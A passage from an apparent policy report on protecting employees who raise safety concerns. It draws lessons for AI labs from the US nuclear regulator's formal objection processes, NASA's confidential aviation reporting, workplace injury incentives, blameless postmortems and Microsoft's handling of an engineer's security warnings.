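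Such a sample is more useful for learning how cases develop. Half of the whistleblowers first reported inside their organisation, but at least 83% eventually reported outside it. AIWI found that people in all six of its named cases had tried internal channels first. Many public scandals therefore began as concerns that a company could have dealt with privately. This supports the idea that the internal stage matters, but it can't show how often that stage works, because concerns resolved internally are missing from the sample.

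Harassment was the most common form of retaliation in the sample (27% to 37% of all cases), followed by unjust dismissal (20% to 30%). So even among these famous whistleblowers, most kept their jobs or lost them for some other reason. Speaking up damaged the careers of 43% to 57%, made little or no difference to 23% to 40%, and helped 17% to 30%. One of those it helped was the environmental campaigner Erin Brockovich, who could not have been fired by the company she exposed because she had never worked there.

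To find out what makes someone speak up, researchers also need to study people who knew about the same problem and kept quiet. Beri and Baker looked for information about whistleblowers' silent colleagues, but it was too sparse and imprecise to publish.

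## The US nuclear regulator's formal process for disagreement

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects the country's nuclear power plants, has some of this missing information. Its staff can formally object to its decisions in two ways. The NRC has asked its whole workforce, including people who have never objected, how they think objecting affects a career. Its inspector general, an internal watchdog independent of the agency's managers, has also compared some objectors' performance ratings before and after they objected.

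### How staff can object

Before the NRC issues a document, the staff who worked on it sign the draft to show they agree with it, a step called concurrence. Lochbaum (2015), in *Chillin’ at the NRC*, cites an inspection report on the Oconee nuclear plant in South Carolina. Ten inspectors and supervisors reviewed it, three of them twice, so it carried 13 signatures. Any of the ten could have filed a non-concurrence, a formal written refusal to agree to the draft.

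In 2006 the agency replaced its offices' separate procedures with a single one. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process* (2010), it worked like this:

1. The employee writes her concerns on a form and sends it to her supervisor, who adds comments.
2. The form goes to the document's sponsor, the team leader or manager responsible for the draft. He consults the staff involved and records what the agency has done about the concerns.
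3. The sponsor puts the form in the package of papers that accompanies the draft.
4. The signer, who gives final approval, reviews the package and talks to the staff involved. He then signs the document or returns it to the sponsor for more work.
5. The form goes into the agency's official records, and the employee has a say in whether it becomes public.

Only employees whose job included writing or reviewing the draft can use this process, and contractors can't. The signer can read a non-concurrence, disagree with it and sign the draft anyway. An employee who doesn't want her name on the document can ask the agency to remove it.

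A differing professional opinion is a formal written challenge to a position the agency has already adopted. Any employee or contractor can file one, and the head of their office or region considers it. An inspector who was not among the ten reviewers of the Oconee report could have challenged it this way, and so could a reviewer whose non-concurrence had failed.

Staff rarely use either process. In Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), Mike King, the agency's executive director for operations, puts the total at about ten cases a year or fewer. The agency had about 2,800 employees when the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2020) surveyed them, so that is at most about one case a year for every 280 employees.

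The rules for both processes forbid retaliation and say that using either process must not count against anyone in a performance appraisal. Renee Pedersen, who managed both processes for many years, wrote in a study of retaliation that it was unclear how offices made sure managers followed the appraisal rule. Her study became public through the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018). Managers must also consider recognising employees whose objections improved an outcome or were otherwise valuable. In 2015, 58% of staff thought that people who raised concerns received positive recognition.

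### The audit of filers' ratings

For the 2010 audit, the inspector general's staff interviewed 43 people who had taken part in non-concurrences. Seventeen had filed one, 14 had sponsored a document that someone objected to, and 12 had been signers. Some of the filers said their managers had lowered their ratings because they filed.

The auditors then read all the available appraisals of the filers they had identified, covering the periods just before and after each non-concurrence. Scores had fallen in three instances, but nothing in the appraisals connected the lower scores with the filing.

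None of the four AI companies has published a check like this, but this one is largely inconclusive. The auditors didn't report how often scores fell among employees who had not filed, so readers can't tell whether the three cases are unusual. Suppose the auditors had both appraisals for all 17 filers they interviewed. The probability that three or more of them would get a lower score by chance is about 24% if 10% of NRC staff do so in an ordinary year, and about 5% if only 5% do.

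The absence of the filings from the appraisals doesn't clear the managers either. Marking someone down for objecting would break the agency's rules, so a manager who did it would be unlikely to say so in the appraisal.

Eleven of the 17 filers were at or above grade GG-15, the top of the ordinary pay scale, and none was below GG-13. Senior people may review more drafts, or junior people may be more afraid to object. Either way, the audit contains almost no evidence about what happens to a junior engineer who files.

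The auditors also found that 30 of the 43 people misunderstood their own rights or duties under the process, and that some sponsors had filled in the form on the objector's behalf. The agency had no complete list of non-concurrences, so it couldn't check whether objectors' ratings had fallen. When the auditors searched its records using the label that every form was supposed to carry, they found seven, and further searching brought the total to 20 in three years. They recommended finalising the rules by the end of 2011, but the agency did not do so until March 2014 (Dingbaum, 2014, *Status of Recommendations*).

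### What filers reported

The best-known figure about the process comes from Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent*, which reported in 2014 that 75% of employees in an internal survey had received poor performance reviews after formally objecting. The survey went only to people whose non-concurrences had closed between 2007 and 2013, and the figure covers only those who responded, so it does not describe the agency's staff as a whole.

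Pedersen's study includes the survey question, which was whether people had experienced any of a list of consequences "as a result of using" the process. One item was "I received a poor performance appraisal". The 75% therefore believed that their objection had caused the poor appraisal, but the survey could not show whether they were right. Government Executive also reported that 25% felt passed over for promotions, but the item on the list was about "career development opportunities", which could include a training course.

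The article doesn't give the number of respondents, but its percentages suggest that very few people answered this question. It reports 75% for poor reviews, 63% for exclusion from work activities, and 25% each for lost opportunities and verbal abuse. These figures would fit a group of eight, with counts of six, five, two and two. But the article also reports that 32% thought the agency had fully considered their views, which would require a group of at least 19.

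One possible explanation is that at least 19 people took the survey, but only the eight with something to report answered the question about consequences. In that case, the six people who blamed the process for a poor appraisal were at most 32% of respondents. This is a guess based on rounding, but it shows why the 75% figure is weak evidence.

A second survey covered cases that closed from 2014 to 2016. According to the NRC study, a smaller share of non-concurrence filers believed their appraisals had suffered than in the first survey, but the response rate was also lower. The agency redacted the percentages because it feared readers might identify the few people who had taken part.

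Lochbaum, who worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group often critical of the NRC, obtained an uncensored copy of the page about differing professional opinions. Lochbaum (2018) points out in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* that percentages such as 11% and 22% suggest nine people answered in 2013. In 2016 every figure was 0% or 100%, and 100% of respondents reported a negative consequence. Lochbaum acknowledges that there could have been only one respondent that year, though more than one filer had told him privately that they had reported bad consequences in the survey.

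The blog post *NRC and the Non-Concurrence Process* (2014) defends the process. It notes that unhappy people are the most likely to answer such a survey. It also argues that the agency will usually uphold its original decision for good reason, since several specialists have normally worked on it and the objector is often one person. An employee who loses the argument may then view every later dealing with her manager negatively. But the post concedes that a manager could, even unconsciously, be harder on an objector in appraisals.

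The agency's spokesman gave Government Executive the counterexample of a division chief who had objected to a staff paper that January and still held his management job. But only a few months had passed, and most filers have less standing than a division chief. In a post that June, the NRC (2014) called the negative feedback the most useful part of its assessment. It promised better training and said supervisors should give people positive feedback for raising concerns.

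### What the rest of the staff expected

The NRC defines a chilling effect as a condition in which an event, or the lack of one, creates the perception that management suppresses or discourages concerns or that raising them will bring reprisal. The perception is enough, even if nobody keeps quiet because of it. When the effect reaches more than one isolated person, the agency calls this a chilled work environment. Lochbaum correctly concludes that the NRC has one by its own definition, but almost any large employer would too, so the size of the problem is more informative.

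The inspector general has surveyed all staff every few years since 1998. These are the results for three of the statements in the survey.

| Statement | Agreed earlier | Agreed in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| It is safe to speak up most of the time | 45% (1998) | 77% |
| Truth can go up the chain of command without fear of reprisal | 37% (2002) | 64% |
| My office's management actively tries to detect and prevent retaliation | 57% (2012) | 49% |

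The large gains on speaking up came before 2009, and neither of the first two figures changed significantly after that. The comparison covers many years and many other changes, so the gains can't be confidently credited to the non-concurrence process, which began in 2006. The share of staff who answered the survey also fell, from 87% in 2009 to 70% in 2015. If people who had lost trust in management stopped answering, the later results are too favorable.

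In 2015, about 62% of staff were willing to use one of the two processes and about 15% were not. Of those who were not, 82%, or about 12% of all staff, said they were worried about negative consequences. The true share may be higher, because nobody asked unsure staff why they hesitated. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* states that only 15% would be willing to raise a concern through a differing professional opinion, which appears to reverse the result.

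Another figure in Pedersen's own study may be reversed. She wrote that about a third of staff believed the two processes harmed careers and about half didn't know. But the survey asked whether staff agreed that each process had "no negative effect on career development". In 2012, 46% were unsure about the differing professional opinions process and about 18% expected harm, which leaves 36% who expected none. In 2015, 51% were unsure. If a third expected harm that year, the share expecting none must have fallen from 36% to about 16% in three years, and Pedersen mentions no such drop. More likely, a third expected no harm and about 16% expected some.

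Other results suggest that roughly one employee in five was afraid to raise concerns or had reason to be. In 2015, 20% had heard of someone in the past year who got a negative reaction after raising a differing view. In a separate federal survey in 2017, 17% disagreed that they could raise concerns without fear of negative consequences, down from 20% the year before.

Formal complaints were much rarer. Pedersen found only about five reports of retaliation in three years, and her records were too poor to show their outcomes. The staff union told members in 2017 that it kept hearing from employees who were afraid to raise issues or believed they had suffered for doing so. Nobody had asked the whole workforce whether they had experienced retaliation themselves.

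The NRC has generally considered that a nuclear plant's management may need to act when 20% or more of its workers report a fear of retaliation. Lochbaum compares the agency with Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant that the NRC kept shut until 2004, partly because of its safety culture. At Davis-Besse, 70% of workers felt free to raise concerns with management, while 69% of NRC staff were willing to use the agency's formal processes. The comparison is unfair to the NRC, since filing a formal objection takes more courage than mentioning a problem to a manager. But Lochbaum has a point that the NRC has for years tolerated a level of fear among its own staff that it made plants fix.

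### Executive review boards

Some nuclear plants check personnel decisions for retaliation before they take effect. In 2004 the owners of the Salem and Hope Creek plants, where there were concerns about safety culture, told the NRC that they had created an executive review board. It examined proposed disciplinary actions, promotions and transfers to make sure nobody suffered for raising a safety concern.

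A reviewer can check four things that the NRC uses as a first test of retaliation complaints at plants: whether the employee raised a concern, whether the proposed action would harm her, whether the people behind it knew about the concern, and whether the concern was at least part of their reason. The first three are usually easy to establish. The fourth is hard for anyone to judge, including a board, but a board can at least make a manager explain his reasons while he can still change his mind.

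Pedersen gives no figures on whether retaliation fell after plants introduced these boards. Her study quotes the Union of Concerned Scientists calling the NRC's interventions at troubled plants "both successful and sustainable", but that praise was for the interventions as a whole. A board also sees only what managers propose, so it may have nothing to review if a manager never puts an engineer forward for promotion. The Salem and Hope Creek list also didn't include ordinary performance ratings.

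Pedersen suggested a similar panel for the NRC, which would advise managers but not overrule them. Some members of the group that worked on her study thought the panel was unnecessary. In one of her hypothetical examples, a supervisor wants to lower an employee's communication rating because the employee's non-concurrence was badly written. The panel would ask whether the employee's other writing had also got worse. If it had not, the lower rating would look like a penalty for objecting, and the panel might advise against it.

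But the panel might also advise the supervisor to justify the lower rating with other examples of the employee's writing. This is sensible advice if the supervisor is honest and the employee really does write badly. But a supervisor who wants to punish her could use it to find a safer excuse, and the panel's approval would make the rating harder to challenge. To prevent this, the panel could compare her rating with those of colleagues who write no better and have not raised objections.

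### The 2026 revision

In March 2026 the NRC revised both processes to make them much faster. In the ADVANCE Act, Congress had directed the agency to keep a disagreement's effect on decisions and schedules in proportion to its importance for safety. An executive order on reforming the agency also called for greater efficiency. Nuclear News reports these times, in business days.

| | Before | Target from March 2026 |
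|---|---|---|
| Non-concurrence | 59 on average or typically | 11–15 |
| Differing professional opinion | 135 (a goal the agency sometimes missed) | 11–21 |

Staff now use a screening tool to rank each disagreement by how much it matters for safety, and the agency spends more effort on those that rank higher. Staff also check whether the agency has already dealt with the same issue. People used to handle cases on top of their normal jobs, but now they work on nothing else until they finish the case. King says that many past disagreements had little bearing on safety and that resolving them could take years. In two trials with non-concurrences, the new process took an average of 7.5 business days.

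A faster process could help objectors as well as the agency, partly because a shorter delay gives colleagues less to resent. In 2010, some filers and signers told the auditors they wanted clearer guidance on timing. A case that was filed in early November and took 59 business days would still be open in late January, when many organisations write appraisals.

The ranking is harder to defend. People often object because they think a problem is more serious than their managers do, so ranking the objection before examining it can decide the point in dispute. If the screener shares the managers' view, a warning about an unlikely but severe accident could be ranked low and quickly rejected. The two trials were evidence of speed, but King's assurance that reviews will be just as thorough has not yet been tested on a difficult case. With about ten cases a year, it may take a long time to learn whether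 reviews are as thorough as before.

Critics such as Lochbaum had complained mainly about fear of retaliation, and none of the changes King described deals with that. He mentioned no new check on filers' appraisals, for instance. A decision in three weeks instead of 12 does little to reassure an employee who expects a worse rating for objecting.

### Non-concurrence at an AI lab

A lab could use something like non-concurrence wherever someone has to approve a written safety report before a launch. Suppose the draft report says the risk that the model will give dangerous instructions is low, and the tester disagrees. In an ordinary launch process, the executive who approves the release may hear about her objection only through her manager, if at all. With a non-concurrence, the report would include her objection in her own words, and the executive would know what she had written before approving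 the launch.

The form would also be a dated record of the warning and the company's answer. If Baig and his managers at WhatsApp had exchanged such forms, they would have had little room to dispute what he reported and when, though they might still have disagreed about his tone. The disadvantage is that everyone who handles the launch report would learn who objected.

Under the NRC's rules, an engineer who knows that a safety filter is off but has no role in the safety report could not file a non-concurrence. A lab would need a route that is open to everyone and works before the launch. The NRC's open route is available only after a decision. That may be soon enough for a model that runs on the company's own computers, because the company can restrict it or take it down, but it would be too late for a model whose weights anyone can download.

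Speed matters more at a lab than at the NRC. A process that took 59 business days would take longer than many launch schedules allow, and managers would be under pressure to ignore it, so the new target of 11 to 15 days is a more useful model. Ranking would be riskier, though, because AI labs have much less experience estimating how likely particular faults are to cause an accident, which nuclear engineers have done for decades. A rank would therefore depend heavily on the opinion of whoever assigned it, and that person should not be someone who wants the launch.

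The NRC's survey results probably understate how much fear a lab would have to overcome. NRC employees have civil service protections, a union contract that forbids retaliation for using these processes, and an inspector general. Their job is to judge safety, and they don't own stock that gains value when the agency approves something. Even so, about one in eight said they would not use the processes because they feared the consequences. Lab researchers who are hard to replace may be less afraid, however.

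At the NRC's rate, a lab with 3,000 employees would get about 11 cases a year, far too few for a statistical audit of ratings to show much. The lab could still have someone outside each objector's management chain review their proposed rating before it became final. That reviewer would need the right to see objectors' earlier appraisals, as the NRC's auditors could, and a list of everyone who had objected, which the NRC didn't have in 2010.

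## Incident reporting systems that keep reports out of appraisals

A list of everyone who has objected would also help a manager who wanted to punish them. In US aviation, pilots, mechanics and others who report safety problems have instead been protected for 50 years by an office that removes their names before the regulator sees the reports.

### How the aviation system works

On December 1, 1974, a TWA flight approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia hit a mountain, and everyone on board died. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

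The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, wanted to collect such warnings. But it also fines pilots and suspends their licences, and it recognised that people would hesitate to trust it with their mistakes, as AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains. It therefore asked NASA, which doesn't enforce aviation rules, to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), it works like this:

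1. Someone fills in a form about an incident or a hazard. A strip on the form holds her name and contact details.
2. NASA screens the report. If it describes a crime, NASA sends it to the Justice Department and the FAA. If it describes an accident, NASA sends it to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. In both cases her name stays on it.
3. With any other report, NASA can contact her for more detail. It then stamps the strip with the time, sends it back to her and keeps no copy.
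4. NASA deletes everything else that could identify her or the other people in the report.
5. If the problem is urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it. It also publishes many of the reports in a searchable database.

Once NASA has returned the strip, it no longer has a record of who wrote the report, but the reporter can prove that she did. She may need that proof, because the FAA can learn of the same incident from someone else, such as a controller who saw it on radar. The FAA may then still find that she broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

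- She broke the rule inadvertently.
- The incident did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that she was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- She reported the incident within ten days of the violation, or of when she knew or should have known about it.

A pilot can fail the first condition without acting deliberately. The law firm Shackelford describes a case in which the safety board upheld a ruling that a pilot's conduct was neither deliberate nor inadvertent, so the pilot lost the protection.

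These protections don't restrain employers. The FAA's promise covers fines and licences, so an airline that hears about a pilot's mistake some other way can still bring it up in her appraisal. Her report stays out of the appraisal only because the airline doesn't know she wrote it. Some organisations forward copies of reports that their staff first filed internally, so the employer may already know who wrote them.

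### What the reports have achieved

NASA generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. In February 2026 it received 8,846, of which pilots sent 69% and mechanics 3%. These figures don't show whether mechanics see fewer problems or report a smaller share of the problems they see.

NASA has issued over 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. It also says the reports contributed considerably to a 1981 rule against distracting pilots at critical stages of a flight, and that the cockpit system for warning of possible collisions began in the programme. This is NASA's own account, and NASA concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the reports prevented. It doesn't verify the reports, according to its *ASRS Database Online*.

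The number of reports is good evidence that people will describe their mistakes under these rules, but it doesn't measure how much of this is due to confidentiality. A pilot who suspects that a controller noticed her error has a reason to file within ten days even if she doesn't care about confidentiality. The FAA stated in 2021 that NASA had never breached the system's confidentiality, which must also encourage reporting.

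### When a low count means silence

Reports to another aviation programme, run by the Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF), fell in 2025. ACSF suggested several possible reasons, including the season, safer flying and lower participation. The news service AIN (2025) thought lower participation was more likely, since NASA was still receiving about 11,000 reports a month. In its own review, ACSF (2026) concluded that its data could show where risk was concentrated but not how much risk had changed.

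Amy Edmondson encountered the same problem in a 1996 study of medication errors, which Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarises. She expected well-led hospital units to make fewer errors. For six months, trained investigators looked for errors in eight units of two hospitals, using patients' charts, visits and confidential reports. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per thousand patient days. Units whose staff rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly tended to have higher error rates, with a correlation of 0.74 (1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly).

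Edmondson's explanation was that staff in those units were more willing to report errors. This is supported by the correlation with coaching, which was 0.79 for errors the investigators knew about only because someone had reported them, but 0.31 and not statistically significant for errors that also appeared in the charts. A second researcher, who had not seen the survey or the error data, visited the units and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the error rates, except for one unit. According to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, managers in the more open units often discussed their own mistakes with staff, while a nurse in a stricter unit said she "was made to feel like a two-year-old".

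Eight units is a small sample, and Edmondson acknowledged that she couldn't separate the errors people made from the errors someone detected. The survey's direct questions about willingness to report also had weaker links with error rates, and those links were not statistically significant. The study therefore doesn't prove that the well-led units were safer, but it gives good reason not to assume that the units with few reports were safer.

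Suppose one team at an AI lab has 40 incidents in a year and reports 75% of them, while another has 60 and reports 20%. The first team files 30 reports and the second files 12. If the lab rates managers on the number of reports, the first manager gets the worse rating, although her team had a third fewer incidents. She could also lower her count to 12 without preventing any incidents, by reacting so badly to bad news that her staff report only 30% of them.

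Rewarding high counts would have the opposite problem, because people could file trivial reports. A better measure is the share of known incidents that staff reported. As Edmondson's investigators did with the charts, a lab could search its logs for incidents and check how many staff had already reported. But this would miss incidents that the logs don't record.

### Rewards for low injury counts

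The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, estimated that 22% of US manufacturers had schemes that rewarded low injury counts in 2010. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) begins with BP's Texas City refinery, where an explosion killed 15 workers in 2005. The refinery had tied bonuses to low injury rates, and an independent panel later found that workers feared reprisals for reporting risky conditions.

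Texas City is one example, but GAO found little research on whether such rewards discourage reporting. Only two of the studies it reviewed looked at how incentives affected reporting, and neither found an effect. Only one of them, a survey of nurses, concerned rewards for low counts. The concern about these rewards came mostly from experts and industry officials. Some of them said that researchers rarely have access to workers' medical records and so can't identify unreported injuries.

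The best study of the question, *Safety, Incentives, and the Reporting of Work-Related Injuries Among Union Carpenters* (Lipscomb, Nolan and colleagues, 2013), surveyed 1,020 apprentices, 85% of those approached. The table gives the share who said that people on their current site reported injuries always or most of the time.

| Policy on the site | Sites with the policy | Sites without it |
|---|---|---|
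| Discipline, or threats of it, for getting injured | 24% | 48% |
| Rewards to individuals for no injuries | 56% | 45% |
| Rewards to the group for few injuries | 57% | 46% |
| Rewards to supervisors for few injuries | 47% | 47% |

Discipline was associated with half as much reporting, while rewards to workers were associated with slightly more. The result for rewards is the opposite of what the experts told GAO, but it doesn't show that rewards encourage reporting, because employers that offer prizes may take more care over safety generally. The apprentices were also estimating how much their colleagues reported, and only about 70 of them worked under a discipline policy. Even fewer worked where supervisors got rewards, which is the policy most like rating a manager on the number of reports.

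In their comments, one worker thought prizes made people try harder to be safe, and another had heard colleagues say to hide an injury because "we'll get a bonus at 100 days". One said that his company fired people two or three months after they reported an injury, once attention to it had faded. That delay would make a dismissal hard to connect to the report. In a smaller survey of 135 plumbers and pipefitters, covered by the trade magazine ENR, 27% had at some point left an injury unreported. Most of them thought the injury was too small to report, but fear of losing incentives was also among the reasons.

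OSHA, the workplace safety agency that also handled Baig's complaint against Meta, had stronger views than this evidence supports. In explaining its new rule, OSHA (2016) cited a GAO finding that rewards for low injury counts may discourage reporting. It also described a company that was rebuilding part of the San Francisco Bay Bridge and offered workers up to $1,500 if nobody reported a recordable injury. California's state auditor concluded that the offer had probably caused significant under-reporting. A worker who reported an injury would have lost colleagues their bonuses too, much as an engineer who delays a launch may keep her colleagues from being promoted.

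Some comments OSHA received described employers that automatically gave poor evaluations to anyone who reported a recordable injury, or made those people ineligible for promotion. Because such a policy punishes people for reporting, the carpenters' experience of discipline is a better guide to its effects than their experience of prizes.

The 2016 rule made it a violation to deny someone a bonus for reporting an injury. OSHA (2018) kept the text but reinterpreted it. An employer may now withhold a bonus after a reported injury, or evaluate managers on their unit's lack of injuries, if it takes adequate precautions to ensure that people feel free to report. OSHA warned that a promise not to retaliate may not be enough, particularly when people lose a substantial reward by reporting. It suggested also rewarding people for spotting hazards, training them in their rights and measuring how willing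 they are to report. The trade magazine ISHN criticised the change and questioned how an employer could make people feel free to report an injury that would lose them a prize.

### Just culture and blameless reviews

"Just culture" is a principle for deciding when a mistake deserves punishment. An organisation that follows it punishes recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk, but not honest errors. Suppose an engineer switches off a safety filter for a test, and a confusing menu applies the change to every customer. She has made an honest error. A colleague who does the same thing to save time, knowing that it will affect every customer, is being reckless. The harm is the same in both cases, so their manager has to find out what each of them knew.

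In a newsletter from GAJSC (2025), a safety group for private and other non-airline flying, a former head of US air traffic services connects this principle to appraisals. He recalls encouraging staff to admit unintentional errors and raise concerns without fear of the "adverse effects of performance management". This is a senior manager's description of his own organisation, so it is better evidence of what he wanted than of what controllers experienced.

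Software companies apply a similar idea in "blameless" postmortems. After a failure, the people involved write down what happened in order, work out what made it possible and list repairs, without looking for a culprit. In the case of the filter, they would ask why one menu could affect every customer and why no alarm went off. The engineer has more reason to give a full account if it can't be used against her. But her manager will probably read the postmortem, and he may still remember in January who switched off the filter. To keep the incident out of her rating, the company needs a rule that covers calibration as well as the postmortem.

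Keeping incident reports out of appraisals can protect careless people. A manager who must ignore incidents may have to give a good rating to an engineer who breaks something every month. The aviation system avoids most of this problem because its protection is narrow. A pilot whom the FAA has found in violation can't use the waiver again for five years, and the FAA can act on anything it learns from other sources. A lab could similarly forbid managers to use an engineer's own report but let them use logs, code and customer complaints, where someone who breaks things every month will leave plenty of evidence.

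A manager who resents a report can abuse the exception for other evidence by looking for some against the person who filed it. A steelworkers' union told OSHA about employers that disciplined injured workers for breaking vague rules such as "work carefully", while colleagues who worked the same way got lighter punishment or none. OSHA answered that a legitimate safety rule has to concern specific conduct, and that employers have to apply it equally to people who reported nothing. Appraisal criteria such as "judgement" and "collaboration" are about as vague as "work carefully", so a lab would need to be as strict as OSHA about how managers use them.

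It is unclear whether any AI lab formally keeps internal incident reports out of appraisals. Anthropic promises to protect people who report possible breaches of its safety policy, but that promise may not keep their reports out of appraisals. A manager could keep the promise by not marking an engineer down for reporting, yet still mark her down for the mistake she reported. California requires large AI developers to report certain serious incidents to the state, but a company can comply and still penalise the engineer who told it about the incident.

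### Why objecting to a launch is different

The crew that narrowly missed the mountain in 1974 had already landed safely, and other pilots could have learned from an anonymous report of their mistake. Anonymity is harder for an engineer who opposes next week's launch, because she has to persuade particular people to change a decision, and they will want to question her. The argument may also continue until the day of the release, whereas NASA can't contact a reporter again after it returns her identification strip.

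A tester at an AI lab who reports a fault is much easier to identify than a pilot who reports an incident. The pilot's report is one of thousands that month, but perhaps only one tester ran the test that found the fault. If her job is to approve the release, everyone waiting for her approval will notice that she hasn't given it. A nuclear inspector who files a non-concurrence is similarly easy to identify.

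Protection from penalties doesn't fit the case of an engineer who objects to a launch either. The FAA waives penalties for pilots who report their own mistakes, but the engineer may not have made one. Her risk is that the people she delayed will be annoyed with her, and they will know about the delay even if they never see her report.

A lab can hide who raised a concern when the concern is a fact that someone else can check. If an engineer privately tells a safety office that a filter is off for certain customers, the office can ask all 12 product teams to confirm their filter settings before their next launch. The team with the fault then has no particular reason to think that one of its own members reported it. This doesn't help a tester who thinks 8% is too high a rate of dangerous answers when her manager has seen the same figure and finds it acceptable, because she will have to argue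 with him under her own name.

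## Microsoft and Boeing put safety into reviews and pay

An engineer who has to argue under her own name might find it easier if the company also judged her manager on safety. Microsoft and Boeing have both tried something similar. Microsoft made security part of every employee's performance review after hackers read US officials' email, and Boeing changed how it weighed safety in executives' pay after two fatal crashes. Neither company made the change mainly to protect people who object, although Microsoft had ignored one such person for years.

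### Andrew Harris's warnings

ProPublica published Harris's account in 2024, supported by interviews with former colleagues. Harris joined Microsoft in 2014 and worked on a team that helped its most sensitive customers after they were hacked. While investigating a 2016 attack on a large technology company, he began examining AD FS, a Microsoft product that let people log in once to use nearly every program they needed at work.

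After months of research, he found a serious weakness in AD FS. It kept a private key on a server that the customer ran. A hacker who broke into that server could copy the key and forge the digital passes that cloud services accept as proof of identity. The passes would look genuine, so the customer would see little sign of a break-in.

Harris reported this to the Microsoft Security Response Center, the group that decides which reported flaws need fixing. Its staff declined to act, arguing that a hacker would first have to get into the customer's own server and that this was the "security boundary", a term the centre had not yet formally defined.

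He then went to the team that managed the login products. He accepted that a permanent fix would take time and suggested telling customers to turn off the single login until then. "Everyone violently agreed with me that this is a huge issue," he told ProPublica, but they objected just as strongly to fixing it quickly. According to Harris, a product manager said a public warning would alert hackers. Turning off the single login would also have stopped federal employees from using their smart cards to reach cloud services, at a time when Microsoft wanted a multibillion-dollar Pentagon contract. The single login also gave Microsoft an advantage over a rival, Okta. The manager allegedly called the choice a business decision, not a technical one.

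After the security firm CyberArk published its own description of the flaw in 2017, Harris raised it again with both teams and with his superiors, who sent him back to the response centre. The next year he learned that a forged pass would also get around the extra codes many companies require at login, and the centre still would not act. He did persuade the New York Police Department to turn off the single login. He left Microsoft in August 2020.

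Four months later, news broke of the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers used this weakness, among others, to steal data from federal agencies. Microsoft then advised customers to turn off the single login, as Harris had proposed three years earlier.

Microsoft did not dispute ProPublica's findings but said that its assessment of the issue had gone through multiple reviews and matched the industry consensus. Some evidence supports this. A CyberArk researcher recalled describing the flaw to about ten security researchers from various companies, who asked what the big deal was. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also told the Senate that hackers had used the flaw in only 15% of the 60 cases the company had identified by then. Harris now works for a competitor, CrowdStrike.

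Harris does not claim that anyone lowered his rating. His warnings failed because the people who could act on them had reasons not to, and former employees said pay was one of those reasons. Product managers earned more by releasing new features that brought in revenue. Nate Warfield, who worked at the response centre, told ProPublica that people in Microsoft's cloud business got promoted for releasing "the next new shiny thing", not for fixing security bugs. Baig described much the same problem at WhatsApp.

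### A security question for every employee

A different break-in led Microsoft to change its reviews. In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China got into the email accounts of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government body that investigated major hacks, found in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the intruders had used a stolen Microsoft signing key from 2016. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021, but it stopped replacing such keys by hand that year after a large cloud outage, and it had not finished building an automatic system.

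The board said Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate" and needed an overhaul. It recommended that the chief executive hold senior officers accountable for a plan with deadlines. It also said Microsoft's leaders should consider giving new features lower priority until security had improved substantially.

In May 2024 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told employees to "do security" if it conflicted with another priority, which he said would sometimes mean putting it ahead of new features. Microsoft also tied part of its senior leaders' pay to security goals, as Tom Warren reported for The Verge. *Microsoft's work to strengthen cybersecurity protection* (Smith, 2024), written testimony to Congress that June, described plans to include security in performance reviews across the company. Smith submitted it the same week ProPublica published Harris's story, so the story probably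 did not prompt the plan.

Kathleen Hogan, then Microsoft's chief people officer, introduced the requirement in an August 5, 2024 memo that GeekWire published. Microsoft's reviews, called Connects, generally take place two or three times a year. Each employee had to adopt a "Security Core Priority", with one part shared by everyone and an optional part specific to their role. Employees then discussed their progress with their managers at later Connects.

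The form also asked, "What impact did your actions have in contributing to a more secure Microsoft?" Employees had to describe what they had done and what they planned to do next. According to an internal document quoted in Slashdot's *Every Microsoft Employee Is Now Being Judged on Their Security Work*, the answer was "a key input for managers" when they recommended rewards. A poor answer could therefore affect promotions, raises and bonuses, but Microsoft did not tell GeekWire how much the answer would count.

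Harris would have found that question hard to answer. He could have described the work he considered the most important of his career by saying that he had warned many people and that one police department had changed its settings. A colleague who had fixed 40 minor bugs would have had more to show. A manager could count a rejected warning as impact, but the question gives them no particular reason to.

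Nadella's instruction might have helped Harris with the product team. By Harris's account, its managers agreed that the flaw was serious but refused to act quickly, largely for commercial reasons. Nadella told employees to settle such conflicts in favour of security, and Harris could have quoted him.

It would have been less useful at the response centre, where staff did not think the flaw met their standard for a fix and so saw nothing to trade off. Likewise, a lab manager who finds a model's test results acceptable can overrule the tester and still believe that he puts safety first.

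Hogan did ask employees to "speak up". But the published text of her memo contains no promise about the ratings of people who do.

### What Microsoft changed, and what remains in 2026

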